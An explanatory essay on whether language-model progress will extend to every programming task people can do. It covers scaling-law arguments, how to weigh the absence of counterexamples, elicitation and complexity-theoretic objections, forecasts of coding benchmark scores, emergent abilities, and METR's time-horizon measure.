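# Will general progress in language models reach every programming task that people can do?

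## The argument and what could count against it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, including program code, by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such models could write short pieces of working code by 2020, and people now give them jobs that would take a programmer a day. It is not yet known whether further general improvement will enable them to do every programming task that people can do, or whether some tasks will remain beyond them however good they get at everything else.

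A common measure of progress so far is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The best-known estimates come from METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives these as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to set an upper bound.

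Developers track a more basic measure, the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. Perplexity is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, about the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes a task score, to computing power, data or model size.

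A model alone only produces text. To build software, it usually works as an agent, with a terminal and other tools, so it can run code, read the error messages and try again over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, a larger budget or further training.

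Contamination, the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data, makes a good score hard to interpret. It happens easily. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an audit in which Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. The remedy is a held-out test, which the model cannot see while it works or trains.

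### Three claims

People who expect AI to master programming often start from the observation that nobody can name a programming task that people can do and language models never will. It is a fair observation, but it tends to grow in the retelling. At least three claims are in play:

- No known barrier: nobody has identified a human-performable programming task that is permanently out of reach.
- No barrier: there is no such task.
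- Arrival by a date: models will do some particular task, say writing a working compiler for a given language from its manual, by the end of 2028.

A task is "human-performable" if a skilled person or team can finish it in a reasonable time with the same information and tools as the model. Much of the later argument depends on this qualification.

"No known barrier" describes what people know, and it could be true even if there were many barriers that nobody had looked for. "No barrier" covers every task, including those for which nobody has written a test. "Arrival by a date" adds a rate of progress, which neither of the other claims includes. Even if someone proved that no barrier exists, the compiler might arrive next spring or only after a millionfold increase in computing power. The compiler could also arrive on schedule while barriers to other tasks remained.

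Most practical disagreements are about whether models will be able to do a task by a certain date, though people often argue as if the question were whether something will always prevent it. General progress can reach different tasks very unevenly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A forecast based only on the general trend would have been much too low for monitoring and much too high for writing serving code.

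### The case from scaling

A careful statement of why general progress should turn into particular abilities comes from someone who doubted it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, reconstructed the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling. More computing power and data lower it without any new idea, so somebody will pay for them.
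2. Loss could fall all the way to the limit set by the text itself. Some of what people write is unpredictable even for a perfect reader, and that residue of randomness is the floor.
3. A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities. Somewhere in the training text is a passage from an advanced mathematics textbook, and a model that could not have written it is still losing something on it.
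4. The abilities arrive soon enough to matter.

The same holds for code as for mathematics. To fully predict a page that shows a program and then its output, a reader must be able to work out what the program does.

nost accepted everything up to the claim about timing and parted from the enthusiasts there. That claim carries the weight because nothing else in the argument connects the two ends of it. The prediction that loss will keep falling concerns the next few years and says nothing about ability. The claims about the floor concern ability and say nothing about the next few years. If one more tenfold increase in computing power makes a model noticeably more able, the forecast of falling loss is a forecast of new abilities. If it takes a hundred tenfold increases, the argument can be sound throughout and have no consequences for anybody alive.

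A more troubling version of the same worry is that most of the abilities people care about might depend on the last small reduction in loss above the floor, a difference so small that testers would need far larger test sets to tell it from noise. For example, the ability to keep the design of a large program consistent might change only one prediction in every million characters and save one bit there (the numbers are only for illustration). Acquiring it would then lower the loss by a millionth of a bit per character. A model in training has many easier improvements to make first, so its loss could keep falling as expected for decades before it acquired this ability.

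Gwern's essay on OpenAI's GPT-3 of May 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimates the size of these slivers. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and by about 2 bits sentences have started to make sense. Always getting "he" or "she" right after a name, instead of guessing evenly between them, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader notices the mistake at once. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People doing the same prediction task reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern saw this as a reason for optimism, because the last bits are the deepest and a model can only keep improving by moving towards understanding. But nost's worry rests on the same premise, since deep abilities that hardly show in the loss may also be the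 last to come.

Gwern saw this and had never found the argument convincing by itself. Success might have required more text than exists, or models many orders of magnitude larger than anyone could build. GPT-3's success changed Gwern's mind. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 with much the same design, and it could pick up new tasks from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, which Gwern had not seen in GPT-2. Gwern estimated that the loss had fallen from about 3.3 to about 1.73, and that another thousandfold increase in computing might lower it to 1.24. If halving the loss had brought these new abilities, a further cut of 30% should bring some improvement too.

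The apparent halving of loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is probably a units error. Gwern converted GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 with a base-2 logarithm, whereas OpenAI's scaling formula for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73, though the two models were also tested on different texts. If anything, this correction strengthens the reply, because a smaller fall in loss produced the same gain in ability.

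The reply is therefore an induction from one step to the next. It is a reasonable one, and later results have supported it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main internal test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing before it answered. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 led to a run of major results. It is now hard to argue that abilities in general arrive too slowly to matter.

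The figures don't show which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 without knowing what they will be. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that not one person on Earth had predicted the abilities. The induction supports the claim that more abilities will come much better than it supports the claim that a particular ability will come at the next step.

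For a while, models improved mainly by means other than lower loss. Zvi points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models' abilities grew enormously through further training and written reasoning. Pachocki lists this among the measure's drawbacks, along with the fact that nobody knows where the floor is (both are in Mint's *Explained*). This weakens nost's reconstruction as a description of how abilities arise. It also helps the enthusiast's case, because an ability that would otherwise depend on the last small reduction in loss may be reachable another way. But further training works best where a computer can check the answer, and a lot of programming work is not like that.

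### What a lack of counterexamples is worth

One argument is that if language models could never do some programming task that people can do, somebody would have found that task by now. The strength of this argument depends on how hard people have looked, and where.

A toy calculation makes the dependence visible. Put the chance that barriers exist at 50% before anyone looks. Suppose that if they exist, they affect 1 in 100 human-performable tasks, and that a tester who tries such a task recognises the barrier for what it is. Testers never report a barrier that isn't there. After *n* tests on tasks drawn at random, the chance of having found nothing is 0.99ⁿ if barriers exist and 1 if they do not, and Bayes' rule gives

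P(barriers exist | nothing found) = 0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 1).

Ten tests leave the probability at 47%, close to where it started, while three hundred bring it down to 5%. The fact that nobody has found one is therefore strong evidence only if people have run many tests.

In practice, testers favour tasks with a clear statement and an answer that a program can grade, rather than drawing tasks at random. They also need some tasks that current models can already do, because a test on which every model scores zero can't rank them. Lee notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, while at work it is often unclear what needs doing and people may disagree afterwards on whether it was done well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes the bias to mechanical grading, which favours clear-cut problems even within computer science. If tasks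 with barriers are ten times rarer among the tested tasks than among all tasks, three hundred tests that find no barrier lower the probability only to 43%.

The assumption that testers recognise a barrier is weaker. When no model can do a task in 2026, testers can't tell from the failure whether models will do it in 2027 or never. People have seen so many failures turn into successes that they sensibly hesitate to call any of them permanent. Suppose testers recognise one barrier in four.

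| Search with no barrier found | Chance of this if barriers exist | Probability that barriers exist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks at random | 90% | 47% |
| 300 tasks at random | 5% | 5% |
| 300 tasks, chosen because they looked reachable | 74% | 43% |
| The same, with one barrier in four recognised | 93% | 48% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but the bottom row is probably closer to the real situation than the second row, and in that case we have learned almost nothing from the search.

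Tests chosen by sceptics who are looking for a barrier provide stronger evidence than random tests. If the sceptics' theory about what models lack lets them pick tasks of which 1 in 10 would have a barrier, and they can recognise one, then thirty failures to find a barrier provide about as much evidence as three hundred random tests. A benchmark that was built to defeat language models, but that models then solved, is therefore better evidence than a long list of ordinary tests passed.

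The toy calculation also gives some support to optimism. It assumes a 50% chance that barriers exist and that, if they do, they permanently block 1 in 100 of the tasks people can do. Before any testing, a task drawn at random therefore has a 0.5% chance of being permanently out of reach. Someone can be quite unsure whether barriers exist and still be confident that models will eventually do any given ordinary task. That confidence depends on the assumption that barriers are rare, which the calculation doesn't support. It is also less justified for the tasks people argue about, because they argue about them on the grounds that models have failed at them so far.

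### Why a failed test proves less than it seems to

A barrier would be hard to recognise because, as Gwern puts it, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means having it generate an answer. If the model writes a correct program that it could not have copied or guessed, that shows it has the ability. If it fails, the cause may be a bad prompt, bad settings or chance. Gwern compares this to a psychologist giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child can easily get a low score on purpose but is unlikely to get a high one by accident.

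There was plenty of evidence for this with GPT-3. In OpenAI's paper, the model scored below chance on a benchmark that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but other people later got it above 70% with better prompts. On translation from French, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than one with only a label for each language. nost relays an explanation from the blogger janus, who looked at the failures and found that the model had often produced a blank line or more French instead of a bad translation. On this account, the model could translate but had not treated the prompt as a request for translation.

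nost pushed the complaint further. The training of a raw language model rewards it for continuing text the way the writer would have, mistakes included, so prompting underrates what the model could do. Comparisons between models have the opposite fault. A larger model is better at the task and also better at guessing which task the prompt means, and researchers credit the whole gain to ability. And when a person tinkers with the prompt until it works, some of the skill on display belongs to the person. nost preferred what the essay calls ecological evaluation, after the way psychologists test a mouse by putting food at the end of a maze. One trains the model a little on the task itself, or rewards it for success, so that there is no doubt about what it is supposed to do.

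This bears directly on Gwern's argument from GPT-3. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model roughly 500 times smaller that had been trained a little on the task. Either GPT-3 had far more ability than the prompts brought out or the extra size had added very little, and nost held that no amount of prompting could show which was true. nost had also said that nobody knew a better method, but withdrew that statement in a note of November 2021 because one had appeared that March, though nost knew of no results for very large models. nost's own bet was that large models would be useful and rather banal.

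The complaint is somewhat weaker for programming, because developers now routinely reward models for code that passes tests. A model could still fail because of bad luck or because it was given too few resources. One way to check for bad luck is to let the model try again from many points in its reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model could still have finished correctly from some earlier point. The categories include near misses, where the model could recover from every point checked, and capability gaps, where it could recover from none, including the start. Capability gaps were the most common kind of failure at both model sizes tested, and fewer than half of the wrong answers were recoverable at all. Researchers can therefore check whether bad luck explains a failure, and for those models it usually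 didn't.

A capability gap is not necessarily permanent, since a different prompt, a better harness or next year's model may close it. But if any failure can be blamed on poor elicitation, then under Gwern's principle no result can count against the optimist, and "no known barrier" becomes true by construction. The principle needs a stopping rule, some amount of honest effort after which continued failure counts against the optimist.

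### The objection from intractability

Some critics think they can prove that a barrier exists without testing any models. Hüttel makes the best-known kind of argument in *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). Program synthesis is the problem of producing a program that provably meets a given specification. It is PSPACE-complete even for quite simple specification languages. Problems in this class are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that any method for solving them needs a running time that grows exponentially, on the order of 2ⁿ steps for a specification of size *n*. Writing the specification in English doesn't make the problem easier, because formal specification languages are in effect fragments of English, so the general problem in English includes the formal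 one. Hüttel concludes that the end of programming is not near.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to programmers too. At a billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years, yet programmers work with specifications much longer than 100 symbols every day. They manage because these specifications are easier than the worst cases, since they resemble earlier ones, break up into parts and leave room for choice. Programmers also ship software with faults in it, which falls short of Hüttel's standard of provable correctness. The claim has to be limited to "human-performable" tasks because a task that nobody can do is no evidence of a gap between people and models. A proof that applies to both cannot show such a gap either.

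Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes the same point against a different argument, a purported proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no machine could feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data. The proof replaces data about human behaviour with data from an arbitrary source, with no acknowledgement of the change. If the proof worked, it would also show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks have done this since 2012. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hopeless because puzzles of its general type are hard in the worst case, even though many individual ones are easy. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that a machine could feasibly learn human-like behaviour.

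Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in a later workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process could feasibly produce something with human command of language, then people are an exponentially unlikely accident. This is evidence against sweeping claims of intractability, though evolution used considerable resources and text prediction may not be a comparable route.

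Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments, when restated precisely, are about learnability. On these arguments, a computer could do the task quickly and a neural network could represent the method, but the network would not learn the method from a feasible amount of data. Such a barrier, unlike Hüttel's, would separate people from models. Whether it exists is the same question as nost's about timing, and so far only experiments provide evidence on it.

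### What strong counter-evidence would look like

Single failures are easy to find and show little, and impossibility proofs have not worked. A pattern of failure could still give a reasonable optimist reason to be less confident, and it would be strong evidence if it met five conditions.

1. Skilled people succeed on equal terms. They get the same specification, files and tools as the model, and somebody actually measures how they do. Otherwise the task may be one that nobody could finish from the information given.

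2. Elicitation and budget are generous. Published failures often fall at this point. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that test language models and found that the median paper used models well behind the best then available, by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on a general index. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" as a whole. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning was switched on. Small economies also multiply: nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would, if independent, preserve 39% together. The audit did not rerun any experiment, so how many of the reported failures would vanish with better models is unknown.

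3. The test is sound and held out. A grader that rejects correct programs manufactures failure, and so does an ambiguous instruction. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives a sensible rule here: one failed item is an observation, and only consistent failure across similar items amounts to a weakness. Contamination usually errs in the other direction, by making a model look better than it is, so failure in spite of it is all the more telling. But a leaked test can hide a real barrier behind memorised answers, and then nobody can tell whether a later rise in scores means anything.

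4. Scores stay flat over several generations of models while general measures rise. A flat line needs some care even so. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of attempts, and one at 98% finishes 36%, so steady improvement can look like nothing for years. Partial credit would reveal it. The test's conditions may also have fallen behind the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three general measures sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived and that a fourth, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, did not. That benchmark allows five submissions and no external tools, which is not how developers have lately been training models to work. As for the general measures, it is best to have more than one, and of different kinds. *general capability and capabilities generally* cautions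 that the models under test partly shape the benchmarks, so that two indices which rise together may share a fault instead of confirming each other. Loss escapes that problem, but misses everything that models gain from reasoning at length.

5. Somebody predicted the failure in advance, from a stated cause. Among a thousand tasks some will lag for dull reasons, such as a lack of commercial interest. If each has a 5% chance of that, fifty will be lagging at any time, and a critic who goes looking will find them. A prediction made beforehand removes that freedom. A stated cause does more, because it implies what should help. Suppose the diagnosis is that models lack grounding, the connection between symbols and what they stand for, which for code is what happens when it runs. Then a model with a terminal should do much better than one without, and no amount of extra text should make up the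 difference. If the terminal changes nothing, the failure may be real, but the critic has the wrong explanation for it and no good reason to expect it to last.

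## Predicting particular coding scores from general trends

Falling loss alone doesn't show when a model will pass a particular test, and this is the weakest point in the four-step argument for scaling. While training GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict its performance on one coding test, HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each problem describes a Python function, the model writes the function, and a program checks it against test cases.

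### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sets out two forecasts. For the first, the company trained smaller models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their loss on its own private code. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing power used in training and c is the floor. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

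The second forecast was for the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce a working function. Here the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula was

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

where E is the average over a chosen set of problems, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. To see how it behaves, suppose that ten times more computing power halves the left-hand side. A model with a typical pass rate of 1% would then reach 10% after the first tenfold increase, 32% after the second and 56% after the third. So a thousandfold gap can separate a model that almost always fails from one that usually succeeds, with a smooth curve between them.

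OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, which OpenAI says has 23 problems, and GPT-4's result was very close to the predicted curve. The predictions were almost as accurate for four of the other groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

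This is good evidence that a general trend can predict a coding score well in advance. But the hardest problems were left out because the method fits the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a small model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. As a result, the method can predict how quickly a rare success becomes common, but not when the first success will come, which is what people usually want to know about a task that models have never done.

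OpenAI also forecast only averages over groups of problems, and it notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. A correct forecast for HumanEval would also have been a poor guide to harder programming. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval, up from 48% for GPT-3.5, but only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode, and its rating on the contest site Codeforces put it below the 5th percentile.

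The thousandfold range may have depended on OpenAI's unusually uniform training methods. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exercise with Pythia, a family of openly published models. The forecasts were for a model with 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and used only models trained with less computing power. They were useful when those models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's computing power. When only smaller models were available, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

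OpenAI's report also describes a misleading trend. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One entry, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible given the odds, after being told how the bet turned out. Larger models were more inclined to judge the bet by its result. Anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend. A critic could have taken the earlier decline for a barrier, since performance fell as models grew and there was a plausible cause.

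### Emergent abilities

Besides reversing, scores can stay near zero as models grow and then rise sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump on the same test came at 68 billion.

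In one of their cases, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, or its training to predict text from left to right, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance without a redesign. Other people also got much better scores from GPT-3 itself, as the earlier discussion of prompting showed. Both results show that OpenAI's researchers, who knew the model best, were wrong about the cause.

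Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the 50-step task that a single mistake ruins. If a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability pᴸ, so the score can appear to leap while p improves gradually:

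| Accuracy per token | Success on a 10-token answer | Success on a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model with 50% accuracy per token looks incapable of the ten-token task, because it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. The model with 90% accuracy seems to have acquired an ability that the first one lacked. On the 100-token task, this apparent jump comes later, between 90% and 99%.

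Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest.

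A sudden rise in a score doesn't mean that the model itself changed suddenly. Coding scores very likely jump even when the model improves gradually, because one wrong character can stop a program from running.

It explains less about when the rise will come. Wei and colleagues had considered the same idea and found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the model's loss on the correct answer improved well before its score did. They could not use this to predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply. To do so, a forecaster needs an accurate curve for p and must know how p relates to success, and small errors in p become large errors in predicted success. On a 100-token answer, a forecast of 98% per token implies 13% success, while 99% implies 37%.

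The success rate is also not really pᴸ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and in code they are probably far from independent. The language's grammar nearly determines most tokens in a program, and only a few are hard to get right. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens that the model always gets right and one that it gets right 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 90%, and the table gives a success rate of 35% for that accuracy. The true success rate is 1%, because it depends entirely on the one hard token.

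Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese test stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The same pattern appeared when the measure was the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the statistic's threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

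Chance in training also makes particular scores harder to predict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point split into two clusters on an addition task, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The clusters remained even with a continuous measure of error. The average over many runs could rise smoothly even though each run either acquired the ability or didn't. A developer that trains one very large model gets the result of a single run, which the average may not predict.

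The strict scoring rule is often the right one for someone who needs working software, because a compiler that translates 99% of instructions correctly is of little use. Whether a model's success came from a gradual or a sudden change inside it matters mainly because a forecaster can measure a gradual change in advance.

### How well task scores can be forecast now

Average scores over many tasks are fairly predictable. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* forecast overall scores on MMLU and on a hard subset of BIG-Bench for models with ten times more computing power, and the forecasts were off by 6 percentage points on average.

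Scores on individual tasks are much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had used a simple curve to relate scores to loss. The tasks were well-known tests and had not been chosen for having irregular scores. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

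Some of the patterns depended more on the experiment than on the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down with scale in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which had a different number of answer choices. On another test, one study showed no trend only because its models were too similar in loss. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to program code could also reverse which of two training collections seemed to produce better models. A flat or falling line in a single study is therefore weak evidence about the task.

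Poor tuning may also explain some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models as small as 4 million parameters under many different settings, such as how quickly training adjusts the parameters. They found an accurate scaling law for loss when they tried 256 settings at each size, but could see none when they tried only 4. Even with the accurate law, small errors compounded when extrapolating to much larger models, and loss is easier to predict than task scores.

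Training data also affects coding scores. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same design and the same sources of text, but with different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. With equal computing power, the two series got different scores on several tests. A forecast from computing power alone therefore assumes that developers will keep using roughly the same mixture. If they put more effort into some kind of programming, the old trend no longer applies.

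Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast task scores without assuming any particular curve. They trained it on 144 training runs of openly published models, with scores on 66 tasks recorded during each run. Some tasks improved steadily, some levelled off and some got worse. Given the first fifth of a new run's scores, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped curve had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues had given that method the true future loss. The network's 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It also predicted well on tasks and model families that weren't in its training data.

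An error of two points is less impressive than it sounds because these models' scores didn't move much. Hu and colleagues report that, across ten well-known tests or groups of tests, always guessing the task's average score from earlier runs would give errors of 2.4 to 8.8 points. The tasks were all classification, with no programs to write, and most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer. The forecaster also needed data from the start of the run it was predicting, so it couldn't predict scores for a model that nobody had begun to train. Perhaps the most useful result is that about 90% of the improvement came from using the task's own earlier scores in a flexible way, and only about 10% from detailed information about loss.

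In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high a score developers can get from a given amount of computing power and whether that stays the same over time, which is closer to the question about dates. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, none of which tests coding. Because most models score lower than their computing power allows, they fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of computing power. They then checked whether 98% of the models released in the next period scored below the curve.

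On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. This is limited evidence of accuracy, since the share can't exceed 100% and so can't be more than 2 points too high. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. Even so, the four curves were stable from one period to the next, while the curve for difficult competition mathematics shifted. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach in mathematics rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

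On the mathematics benchmark, a model's date predicted its score better than its size did. Coding probably behaves more like mathematics than like general knowledge, because a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. If so, forecasts of coding scores based on computing power will tend to be too low as long as training methods keep improving, and nobody has a scaling law for that improvement.

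### A claim of flat scaling

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU stayed at 19% to 20% across models from 70 million to 30 billion parameters, although the loss on those questions fell by 31%. At first, this looks like evidence that general progress does not reach some tasks. Accuracy on arithmetic rose over the same range from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concluded that on tasks that depend on knowledge, models of this kind gain little from growing beyond one or two billion parameters.

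Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on OPT and Pythia, two model families published in 2022 and 2023. By then the result was already out of date for language models in general. Wei and colleagues had found that three other families scored no better than chance on MMLU as a whole at around 10 billion parameters or fewer, and well above chance at 70 to 280 billion. Marín's scores were flat mostly in the range where other models' scores were flat too. GPT-4, also trained to predict the next token, had scored 86%.

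The test also may not have measured what the models knew. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a steady 20% suggests a habit such as preferring one letter. In a second experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions before any intervention, and Marín does not explain the difference. Marín says that the results concern these implementations and may not carry over to newer systems. The results do show that loss can fall by a third with no gain in a score. But they do not meet most of the conditions for a convincing barrier, because the models were old, the elicitation was minimal and the flat stretch ended in larger models.

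### How METR measures the time horizon

All these forecasts are about scores on a fixed test, and such tests wear out as models master them. METR's time horizon avoids part of the problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

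P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here, t is the time people take, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half, which is how the horizon is defined.

On this curve, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6 (made-up but realistic values) would have a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a task of a little over three hours, and 23% for a 64-hour task. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model will reliably complete two days' work, or that it will fail at every longer task.

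METR keeps a running list of results for models going back to 2019 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR cautioned that this figure, too, was noisy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's results from an expanded suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

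The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks. METR (2026) estimated it at 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on the original suite and 131 on an enlarged one. The differences matter a great deal for anybody who wants to set a date. Going from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours) takes a little under six doublings:

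| Estimate of the doubling time | Days | Time from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 | 2.6 years |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 | 2.0 years |
| November 2026 update | about 110 | 1.7 years |

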